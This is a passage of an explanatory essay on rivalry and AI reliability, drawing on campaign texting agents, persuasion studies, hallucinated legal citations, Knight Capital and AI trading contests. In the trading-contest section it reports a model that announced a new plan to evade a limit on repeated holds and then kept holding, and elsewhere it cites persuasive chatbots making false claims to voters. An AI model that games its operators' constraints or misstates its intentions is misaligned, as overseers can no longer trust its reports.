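AI-generated ads attracted more attention than texting agents, but they are weaker evidence of how much unreliability campaigns accept. Staff can watch a finished ad before it airs, so someone has usually approved any words it falsely attributes to an opponent. The Texas Senate race shows how rivals can match each other's use of AI. Ken Paxton released an AI-generated video of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Cornyn later answered with an AI-generated video about Paxton. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reports that after winning the nomination, Paxton used an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico.

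Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September, up from 33 in May. Spending on them grew from about $20 million to just under $80 million. Republican candidates or groups supporting them accounted for 80% of the ads and 83% of the spending, and 69% of the ads carried no AI disclaimer. The project warns that its count is too low because nobody can reliably tell which ads used AI.

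### How well chatbots persuade

A study published in *Nature* in December 2025 suggests why a campaign might want an agent. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the United States, Canada or Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. By comparison, political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

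Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival.

| Election | Chatbot's candidate | Increase in share who would vote for that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 |
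| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

The chatbots worked for both sides, so if two campaigns reached the same voters, their effects might largely cancel out, as in the earlier example of tied contestants with identical agents. The experiment didn't test this, because each participant heard from only one side. Chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country and with every model, so two rivals who use the same model may have different failure rates.

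The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), measured opinions on policies instead of candidates. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points. Instructing a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals, while tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point.

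The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, but that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

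When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying doesn't seem to be what persuaded people. The false claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly. A campaign that chose its agent only by how many voters it won over could therefore end up with a less accurate agent without intending to. A simulated election in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) supports this.

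A later set of experiments suggests that AI loses much of its advantage when its texts are short. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. If campaigns keep their texts short, an agent's main advantage is probably the number of voters it can talk to.

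These effects may not carry over to real campaigns. Participants in the study of candidates knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to take part, whereas about 99% of the people texted in Wisconsin didn't reply. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, expects that it will be very hard to get people to engage with these chatbots at all outside experiments (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*).

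### What an agent could add to a candidate's margin

We can roughly estimate the effect by combining the Wisconsin response with the American results. If 10,000 voters chat with an agent and each becomes 3 percentage points more likely to vote for its candidate, the candidate gains about 300 votes. In a race with a million voters, that changes the margin by 0.06 points if all the votes come from the rival. With the larger effects from Canada and Poland, the margin might change by 0.2 points. By comparison, the agent in the earlier model added a full point when it worked.

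If luck again has a spread of 4 points, a gain of 0.06 points raises a tied candidate's chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points, but raises the chance of a candidate who is 6 points behind by only 0.2. A campaign in a tied race therefore has about three times as much reason to want the agent as one that is 6 points behind. How much failure a campaign should tolerate depends on how bad a failure could be. In the next table, a failure is a single event that hurts the whole campaign, such as a widely shared screenshot of the agent saying something hateful.

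| Candidate | Tolerated failure rate if failure costs 1 point | If failure costs 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points ahead | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Tied | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 6 points behind | 6.8% | 2.9% |

Someone rewarded for each point would tolerate 5.7% in the middle column and 0.5% in the last. So rivalry greatly changes how much unreliability a campaign should accept only if a failure could be disastrous. If the worst failure loses only a point, rivalry makes little difference, because gains and losses are both small compared with luck and each extra point matters about as much as the one before.

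Even the smaller loss would be hard to rule out by testing. A 5.7% chance of such a failure over 10,000 independent conversations is a rate of about one in 170,000. To rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence, a campaign would need about half a million test conversations without a failure, roughly fifty times as many as the Wisconsin agent held. Campaigns therefore have to rely partly on safeguards, such as passing sensitive questions to staff. Common faults are much easier to find. A few test questions should reveal a wrong election date in the approved material before the agent repeats it to thousands of voters.

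### Who used the agents, and why

Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI". He had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people didn't want. His campaign used chatbots to text voters anyway, a choice he called probably the most complicated decision of the race.

The theory predicts the most interest in AI agents from candidates who are only slightly behind. A candidate who is far behind has little to lose if an agent fails, but also very little to gain from using one. Parsi, an underdog who overcame his own objections to AI, therefore doesn't clearly fit the theory. He told CBS News that he wanted voters to feel heard. He may also have had few other ways to reach them, since he told The Intelligencer (2026) that he didn't expect much help from the national party. A candidate with few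 staff could want an agent to reach voters even if the opponent would never use one.

The Wisconsin race doesn't settle the question either. Taylor won by a wide margin, but Defend Our Courts had to decide whether to use Convos before anyone knew the result. Its cofounder Joe Bachman told Wisconsin Public Radio that he turned to Convos after seeing that most residents were still undecided less than two months before the election. Taylor's campaign said it couldn't control outside groups. A serious failure could have hurt Taylor's reputation for years, while the group would have suffered only part of that harm. Outside groups may therefore accept more risk than the candidates they support.

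Campaigns had tried AI callers before the midterms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world* (2023) reports that Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat hoping to unseat a Republican congressman, used an AI caller named Ashley to make thousands of calls to likely primary voters. She lost the primary. Like Parsi, she was a challenger, but two cases that made the news don't show how often other challengers or incumbents used similar tools.

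### Why Republicans adopted AI faster

Party seems to matter at least as much as the state of the race. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* cites a survey in which 64% of Republican political consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, puts the Republican lead in AI use at about 20 percentage points and reports that the gap persisted as both parties used AI more.

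Closeness alone can't explain this gap, because a race between a Republican and a Democrat is equally close for both. Being behind could explain some of it, since Axios describes the Republicans' congressional majorities as "imperiled". But people in both parties also point to culture. Wilson told NPR that concerns about AI's effects on the environment and jobs carry more weight among Democrats. Higher Ground Labs lists similar concerns, along with doubts about authenticity and large technology companies. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini.

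These figures cover all uses of AI, including drafting speeches and analysing data, so they don't show that Republicans were ahead in texting agents. Parsi and Defend Our Courts were both on the Democratic side, and Axios reported that Republican agents that would phone voters were still "on the horizon".

Strategists in both parties talk about AI in terms of winning. Wilson, whose organisation encourages conservative campaigns to adopt new technology, said, "We're focused on winning with the tools that we have." Speakers at a Higher Ground Labs event in June warned that while Democrats got comfortable with AI, Republicans were "figuring out how to win with it". Both organisations promote campaign technology, so they have reason to stress the danger of falling behind. Their statements are evidence that rivalry encourages adoption, but not that it shortens testing.

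Some vendors object to the agents. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told NPR, "I don't think it's ethical to use generative A.I. to communicate with voters." Rifkin thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. NPR doesn't report that either of them refuses to sell agents. Both run established texting companies that could lose business to new competitors.

### Two earlier tools that failed on the day

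Orca, which was ordinary software and not an AI agent, shows how rivalry can interfere with testing. Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign built it so that more than 30,000 volunteers at polling places could record which supporters had voted, and the campaign could contact the rest. The campaign kept Orca secret from Barack Obama's team, and many volunteers first used it on the morning of the election. Many couldn't log in, and the system stopped working for part of the day. Romney lost the national vote by about 4 points, so the failure probably didn't decide the election.

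Secrecy can cut testing short even when nobody is racing to deploy first. This could happen with texting agents too. Santalucia told NPR that some clients don't want to share their "secret sauce". But rivalry doesn't always cut testing short. In the same election, Obama's team rehearsed failures of its own systems in the weeks before the vote.

The state party that ran the 2020 Iowa Democratic caucuses commissioned the app that failed there, which local officials were meant to use to report results. A company called Shadow built it in a few months, and the party didn't properly test it at statewide scale. A coding error made the system report only part of the data, the backup phone lines jammed, and the party took three days to publish full results. The party had no candidate of its own to help, so a fixed date and a small budget can produce an under-tested tool even when its users have no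 rival.

### How researchers could test the effect of a close race

NPR had trouble establishing how many campaigns were texting voters with generative AI, and there appears to be no public breakdown by how close each race was. Such data could help distinguish between four explanations.

| Explanation | Who should adopt agents most readily |
|---|---|
| Rivalry | Campaigns in close races, especially those slightly behind |
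| Party culture | Republicans, in safe and close seats alike |
| Scarce resources | Campaigns with few staff or volunteers, even in hopeless races |
| A fixed deadline | Any group that must act before election day, including non-partisan ones |

A researcher would need the date of each campaign's first text sent by an agent and a forecast of the race from before that date. The final result would be a poor substitute for the forecast, because campaigns don't know it when they decide whether to use agents. Comparing campaigns within each party would remove most of the effect of party culture. The comparison would also have to account for funding, because close races attract more money and richer campaigns can afford more tools and more testing.

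Following the same campaigns over time would be better still. Some races tighten for reasons unrelated to technology, such as when a scandal hurts the favourite. If rivalry speeds up adoption, campaigns in those races should start using agents sooner than similar campaigns whose races didn't change. To test whether they also become less careful, researchers would need vendors' records of how many trial conversations each campaign ran before launch and how many known mistakes it left unfixed.

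## Why do lawyers keep filing AI work they have not checked?

Litigation leaves a better record of AI failures than campaigning does, because a judge who finds an invented court case usually describes it in a public order. The best-known order came in June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in which two lawyers had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Judge P. Kevin Castel's reply that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, Castel found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and then misled the court.

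A hallucination is false content that an AI system presents as fact. When judges name the tool that produced one, it is usually a chatbot rather than an agent. But the lawyer, much like a campaign with a texting agent, has to decide how much of the output to check before other people see it.

### What the database of cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 912 cases in late January 2026, 1,352 in April and 2,184 on October 10. By November 23 it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

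Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, and a few in which the court discussed AI use without confirming it. It misses fake citations that nobody notices and those in cases that settle before a court addresses them. Many entries record only a warning. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

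The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may come from delays in finding decisions, because he keeps adding older ones. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries came from earlier quarters. Even so, the fourth quarter is on pace for only about 200 cases, which suggests at least part of the decline is real.

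Errors may also have become harder to notice. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations from real cases (Calvert, 2026). Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge can detect an invented case with one search, but has to know a dispute well to recognise a needless concession.

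### Small firms and plaintiffs

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analysed 114 US cases from the database in which a lawyer's filing contained errors known or suspected to come from AI. The cases dated from June 2023 to early October 2025 and involved 129 firms and public offices. Half of these were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. The rest, such as bankruptcy and family matters, fit neither label.

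Small firms have fewer people to check a brief and less money for research tools, whatever their chances of winning. A small firm that sues a large company may also be an underdog, and underdogs can tolerate higher failure rates than favourites. But not every plaintiff is an underdog, since some people sue because their case is very strong.

A made-up example shows how Pfefferkorn's pattern could arise without any gambling. Suppose plaintiffs and defendants each file 1,000 briefs, and small firms write 900 of the plaintiffs' briefs and 400 of the defendants'. On either side, a small firm's brief has a 5% chance of ending up in the database and a larger firm's has a 1% chance. Plaintiffs' lawyers would then produce 46 entries and defence lawyers 26. Small firms would account for 90% of the entries and plaintiffs' lawyers for 64%. The real figures are 90% and 65%, the second of which excludes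 cases that fit neither the plaintiff nor the defendant label.

A researcher would need to know how many briefs small firms write for each side, how often they use AI, and how often someone checks their citations to replace these made-up inputs. Differences in checking could distort the comparison, because a lawyer working alone for a plaintiff may face a large defence firm that can check every citation, while a defence firm's mistakes may go unnoticed.

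A better test would compare the same lawyer's strong and weak cases, much as Genakos and Pagliero compared the same weightlifter in different positions in a competition. If lawyers gamble when they are behind, they should file more invented citations in cases they expect to lose. A single case can't show whether they do. Ward and Smith's *Don’t Let Your Lawyer’s AI Problem Become Yours* describes a lawyer who lost a motion in an Alabama bankruptcy court after misrepresenting what her sources said, then asked the court to reconsider in a filing with even more hallucinated citations. She may have been gambling because she was losing, but the same filings could have come from a lawyer who used the same faulty method every time.

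### Errors at large firms

The Alabama lawyer worked for one of the largest firms in the United States, which paid more than $55,000 of its opponents' legal fees. In April 2026 another leading firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to a New York bankruptcy court about errors in an emergency motion and other filings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found the errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) quotes Sullivan & Cromwell as saying that it had policies on AI use but that these "were not followed".

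Ignorance isn't always the reason lawyers file unchecked AI work. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses a Delaware court's decision in November to fine a lawyer $2,500 over quotations that didn't exist. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. When someone pointed out the false quotations, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. Lack of money is also an unlikely explanation for a firm like this, though an emergency motion leaves little time for checking.

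### How lawyers explain themselves

Many lawyers say they were short of time. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to three court cases in which lawyers gave this reason for not checking citations carefully. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in a Delaware federal case said he had received a filing at the last minute. The judge fined two of the lawyer's colleagues $3,000 each. Pfefferkorn also mentions heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, illness and caring for relatives.

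Other lawyers misunderstood what the software would do. According to Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, an Oklahoma lawyer asked ChatGPT to make his writing "more persuasive" and didn't expect it to add citations. A California lawyer asked it to "enhance" his briefs and used other AI tools to check for errors, but never read the enhanced versions. Some explanations are unconvincing. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) describes a Nebraska lawyer who denied using AI and said he had uploaded a working draft by mistake. The state's high court referred him for discipline.

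None of these lawyers said they took a risk because they were losing. They had good reason not to admit it if they did, since a judge would probably punish a deliberate gamble more severely than an oversight. Wanting a more persuasive brief is a competitive motive, but lawyers with strong cases have it too. The time pressure they describe also differs from that of a race to deploy first, because a court deadline applies even if the other side is slow, and a lawyer seldom gains by filing a week before the opponent.

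### People without lawyers

Most US entries in the database concern people representing themselves. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 of these and 587 that concerned lawyers. Cost is a simpler explanation than rivalry for why people without lawyers use AI. A chatbot is free or cheap compared with a lawyer, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 for a single search. Rivalry may still matter to some of them, since they have opponents too and many are underdogs.

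Many of these people also don't know that AI can invent cases, so they aren't choosing to take that risk. Their questions may make errors more likely. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that when people describe a dispute in everyday language, or start from a popular misconception about the law, a model may build its answer on the mistake.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

Some legal research tools look up documents before they answer, which should reduce hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading commercial tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tools tested are now out of date.

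*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four AI models, on 317 questions about European data-protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the area of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. The best system, which used GPT-5, gave such answers to 8% of the civil-code questions and 20% of the data-protection questions. Only 1.5% of the claims in its data-protection answers were faulty, but the average answer contained 18 claims. Small error rates add up over a long answer, as they do over an agent's many steps.

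Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked whether more than 8,000 of the resulting citations were real. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version in 2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If fakes occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. All these models are at least a year old, and the fall in court cases involving fake citations suggests that today's tools do better.

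AI can help with the checking too. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, an agent built on GPT-5 found 84% of them, but most of the passages it flagged were fine. Anthropic's Claude Code found fewer errors, 63%, but about three-quarters of its flags were right. Most of the models tested as agents found over 80% of the citations with nonexistent cases or wrong case names, but they were worse at finding wrong page numbers.

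A person can also quickly check that a case exists. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers a free search that finds a case from its citation. A lawyer who wanted to gamble on a bold argument could still take a few minutes to remove the invented cases. Leaving them in looks more like inattention or misplaced trust than a calculated risk.

### The opponent as checker

Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for each other's mistakes. Finding an invented case weakens the other side's argument, and the court may order that side to pay for the time spent finding it. Barago describes an Oregon appeal in which the payment was just over $8,000. In a California case, the court allowed a defendant to refile a motion without its hallucinated cases but not to replace them with new ones, so the error left the defendant with a weaker argument.

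The consequences can be much worse. In the New York case *Flycatcher v. Affable*, another party's lawyers found many false citations in Affable's brief and asked its lawyer to correct them. When he did nothing, they told the court. After he filed more AI-generated documents and gave untrue answers at a hearing, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial.

Rivalry can make a lawyer more careful, because an opponent makes mistakes more likely to be noticed and more harmful to the lawyer when they are. A lawyer who drafts a will has no opponent looking for errors in it. But opponents may also miss mistakes, since they have deadlines and AI tools of their own. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a dispute after both sides had used AI to argue it.

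Sometimes the opposing lawyer misses the fake citations, or even repeats them. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter, and the other side's lawyer unknowingly repeated them in a draft order that the trial court adopted. Her client later appealed because the order relied on fake cases, but the appeals court held that he had lost the right to complain. In another California case, the court fined the lawyer at fault $10,000 but refused to award his opponents their legal fees, partly because they hadn't spotted the fake citations.

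### The expected cost of an unchecked brief

Most recorded penalties are modest. Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers listed a payment of more than a dollar. The median of those payments was $3,000, and the largest, in an Oregon case, was $110,204. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries.

Suppose a lawyer can check the 20 citations in a brief in three hours, and values that time at $900. Without the check, the brief has a 22% chance of containing an invented case, and someone notices half the time, so the lawyer has an 11% chance of being caught. About 27% of the recorded cases led to a payment. If a typical payment is $3,000, the expected fine is about $800 for a lawyer who is caught and about $90 for one who skips the check. A lawyer who considered only the fine would skip it. A few very large penalties raise the true average payment,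 but that average would have to be about $30,000 for fines alone to make checking worthwhile.

Being caught has other consequences for lawyers, such as lost clients, time spent answering the judge and sometimes a lost case. The table shows how much being caught must cost in total before a $900 check of the filing pays for itself.

| Chance the brief contains an invented case | Chance someone notices | Cost of being caught above which checking pays |
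|---|---|---|
| 74% | 50% | $2,400 |
| 22% | 90% | $4,500 |
| 22% | 50% | $8,200 |
| 2% | 50% | $90,000 |

Damage to their reputation probably costs most lawyers more than $8,200, so many who skip the check may be misjudging the risk. As tools improve, though, skipping it becomes more sensible for the lawyer. If only one brief in fifty contains an invented case, finding each one means checking fifty briefs on average, which costs $45,000.

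The strength of the case also affects whether a lawyer should check. Suppose the lawyer earns a third of a $100,000 award, but only if the client wins. If being caught meant losing the case, it would cost a lawyer with even odds about $16,700 in expected fees, but a lawyer with a 10% chance of winning only about $3,300. In the 22% and 50% example, only the lawyer with even odds should check. If being caught also did $10,000 of damage to each lawyer's reputation, both should check. Again, penalties outside the contest do the most to change the underdog's decision.

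Some judges doubt that fines work. According to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research*, a federal judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* disqualified the lawyers instead of fining them, reasoning that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases of unchecked AI work. But the number of cases is weak evidence that fines fail, because lawyers' use of AI was growing at the same time. There might have been many more cases without the fines.

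### Agents that do a whole legal job

Companies now sell lawyers AI agents meant to do legal jobs from start to finish. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, told NPR that hiding the steps in between is "where mistakes happen", even for careful people. Documented cases of an agent filing a brief without any human review are hard to find. The database can't show whether agents cause more errors than chatbots, because it doesn't identify the tool in about four-fifths of the US entries involving lawyers.

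Patrice also expects AI to push law firms from charging by the hour towards charging by the job, which could tempt lawyers to accept an AI's first draft. A lawyer on a fixed fee has to absorb the $900 for three hours of checking that an hourly lawyer could bill to the client. Many plaintiffs' lawyers in the United States already work for a share of the award, so they can't bill for checking either. That could explain some of the difference between plaintiffs' and defence lawyers in Pfefferkorn's data, even if neither group takes more risk when it is losing.

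## What happens when trading firms deploy software too early?

Faulty trading software can ruin a firm in less than an hour. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on unintended trades its software made in 45 minutes. The software was an ordinary program, not an AI agent, but like an agent it acted without anyone approving each step. Knight had started using it without noticing a fault that a simple check would have found.

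### How Knight lost $460 million

The trouble began years earlier, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old part of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

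On July 3, 2012, the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers each day, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

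On the morning of the launch, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept trading long after it had filled the customers' orders.

Senior staff saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the software that placed the orders. Its engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which switched on Power Peg there too. The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Closing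 these positions cost it about $10 million per minute of faulty trading.

### Deadline, rivals or carelessness?

Knight changed its router that week because of the launch date. A broker that wasn't ready might have lost customers to one that was, although the SEC's order doesn't mention rivals or staff being short of time.

Most of the mistakes began before the deadline was set. Power Peg had sat unused on the servers for nine years. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. It knew how to be more careful, since other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one had software that automatically stopped some strategies when they lost too much.

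Rivalry is also a poor reason to skip such a cheap check. If a second technician's review of the eight servers cost $500, it would pay for itself by preventing one such loss in about 900,000 installations. The review would have taken minutes and wouldn't have delayed the launch.

Carelessness therefore explains more of the failure than the deadline does, but the deadline may have made the fault harder to find. Orders with the reused flag probably didn't arrive until the programme began, so installing the code in stages couldn't reveal the problem, though a trial with a few real orders might have. Competition could also have led Knight to spend too little on safety over the years, but the SEC's order contains no evidence of that.

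### A race worth £2

Trading firms race each other thousands of times a day. Suppose a company's shares trade on two exchanges and the price jumps on one. For an instant, a seller on the other exchange is still offering shares at the old price. Fast traders race to buy them while the seller races to cancel the offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the arms race on the design of exchanges, which process orders one at a time. Even if every firm learns of a price change at the same moment and has identical equipment, the exchange still processes one order first, and the firm that sent it takes the profit.

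Ordinary market data show only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. When some firms succeed and others fail at almost the same instant, the messages reveal a race. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. Most often, the winner was 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead of the first loser. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races.

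Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. Ordinary investors pay for much of this, because traders who risk selling at an old price protect themselves by offering everyone slightly worse prices. The cost is about 50p on a £10,000 trade.

Faster equipment mostly changes which firm wins the money, but firms keep buying it. Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of $10 million a year, and each can buy an upgrade for $2 million a year. If neither upgrades, each makes $5 million. If only one upgrades, it wins every race and makes $8 million, while the other makes nothing. If both upgrade, each makes $3 million. Each firm makes $3 million more by upgrading, whatever the other does, as with the two tied campaigns that could both deploy an agent. The firms then face the same choice with the next upgrade. Firms that once measured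 the race in thousandths of a second now measure it in millionths and even billionths.

Neither study examines how well the firms test their software, but the money at stake suggests how expensive a delay could be. A firm that won a fifth of the $5 billion would earn about $20 million a week. If it lost every race during an extra week of testing a faster program, the testing would have to cut the chance of a Knight-sized loss by more than about 4 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is an extreme case, since a slower firm would still win some races and could try the program on one exchange first.

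Checks that run during trading also take time. A firm that takes 10 millionths of a second to check each order for mistakes could lose many races to rivals that skip the check.

### Language models with $10,000 each

AI agents are too slow for these races, but they can make trades that take minutes or hours to pay off. The research company Nof1 has tested this in a series of live contests called Alpha Arena. In the first, which ended on November 3, 2025, six language models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency futures, which are bets on whether a currency's price will rise or fall. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model received market data and the state of its account every two or three minutes, then decided what to do without human help.

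Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI each lost more than 40% of their money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came last. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* gives somewhat different figures for those four, but the six models together lost nearly 30% by either count.

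A week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated random trading in the same currencies, with similar borrowing and about as many trades. Random trading did as well as the leading model about 10% of the time. If each random trader has that chance and six trade independently, the chance that at least one does as well is 47%. By the end, none of the models had done clearly better than chance.

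The second contest gives another reason to doubt the ranking. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, describes how eight models traded US shares from November 20 to December 3, 2025. Only xAI's Grok 4.20 made money, gaining about 12%. Shortly afterwards, Aigazine reported that Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the only models to profit in the first contest, were each down about 40%. All these models are now at least a year old, and two contests of about two weeks each couldn't have shown which model traded best.

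The contests are more useful for finding faults. In early trials, Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest and stated this order, but several models still read them as oldest to newest. Some were also confused by instructions that used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. When Nof1 limited one model to three "hold" decisions in a row, it announced a new trading plan to get round the limit and then went on holding. A firm could find faults like these in a few days of testing, but would need years to learn whether an agent picks good trades.

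Nof1's changes also increased the risk. The models had been losing money on fees by trading too often, so Nof1 encouraged them to make fewer, larger bets and let them borrow. At one point Anthropic's Claude, with about $10,300 in its account, bet about $67,000 on bitcoin. A 1% fall in the price would have cost it 6.5% of its money. The models' goal was to make as much profit as possible, whatever the others earned, so the contests don't show whether rivalry makes AI models gamble.

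### Trading agents for 29 million customers

Small investors can now use such agents too. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. In late September it offered all of its roughly 29 million customers built-in agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That would be about 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for information as well as trades.

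Robinhood acknowledges that the AI agents trading for its customers can misread instructions, use old information and behave unpredictably, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. An agent can spend only the money in its own account, and customers can limit the size of its trades. By default, customers must approve each trade, though they can turn this off to let an agent trade while they sleep.

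Customers bear the trading losses, while Robinhood may gain business from other brokers. Robinhood argues that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and compares using one to asking the internet or a friend. Roberts notes that the law on who is responsible remains unclear. If Robinhood's view prevails, it has less reason to test the agents than a firm that trades its own money, though bad results would still hurt its reputation.

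Rivalry probably plays some part in the launch. The brokers eToro, Public and Coinbase already let customers connect their own agents, and Roberts expects them to offer built-in ones soon. 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, quotes a Robinhood vice president as saying that anyone who doesn't use Robinhood is at a disadvantage. This makes investing sound like a contest, although how much money they end up with matters more to most savers than whether they beat other investors.

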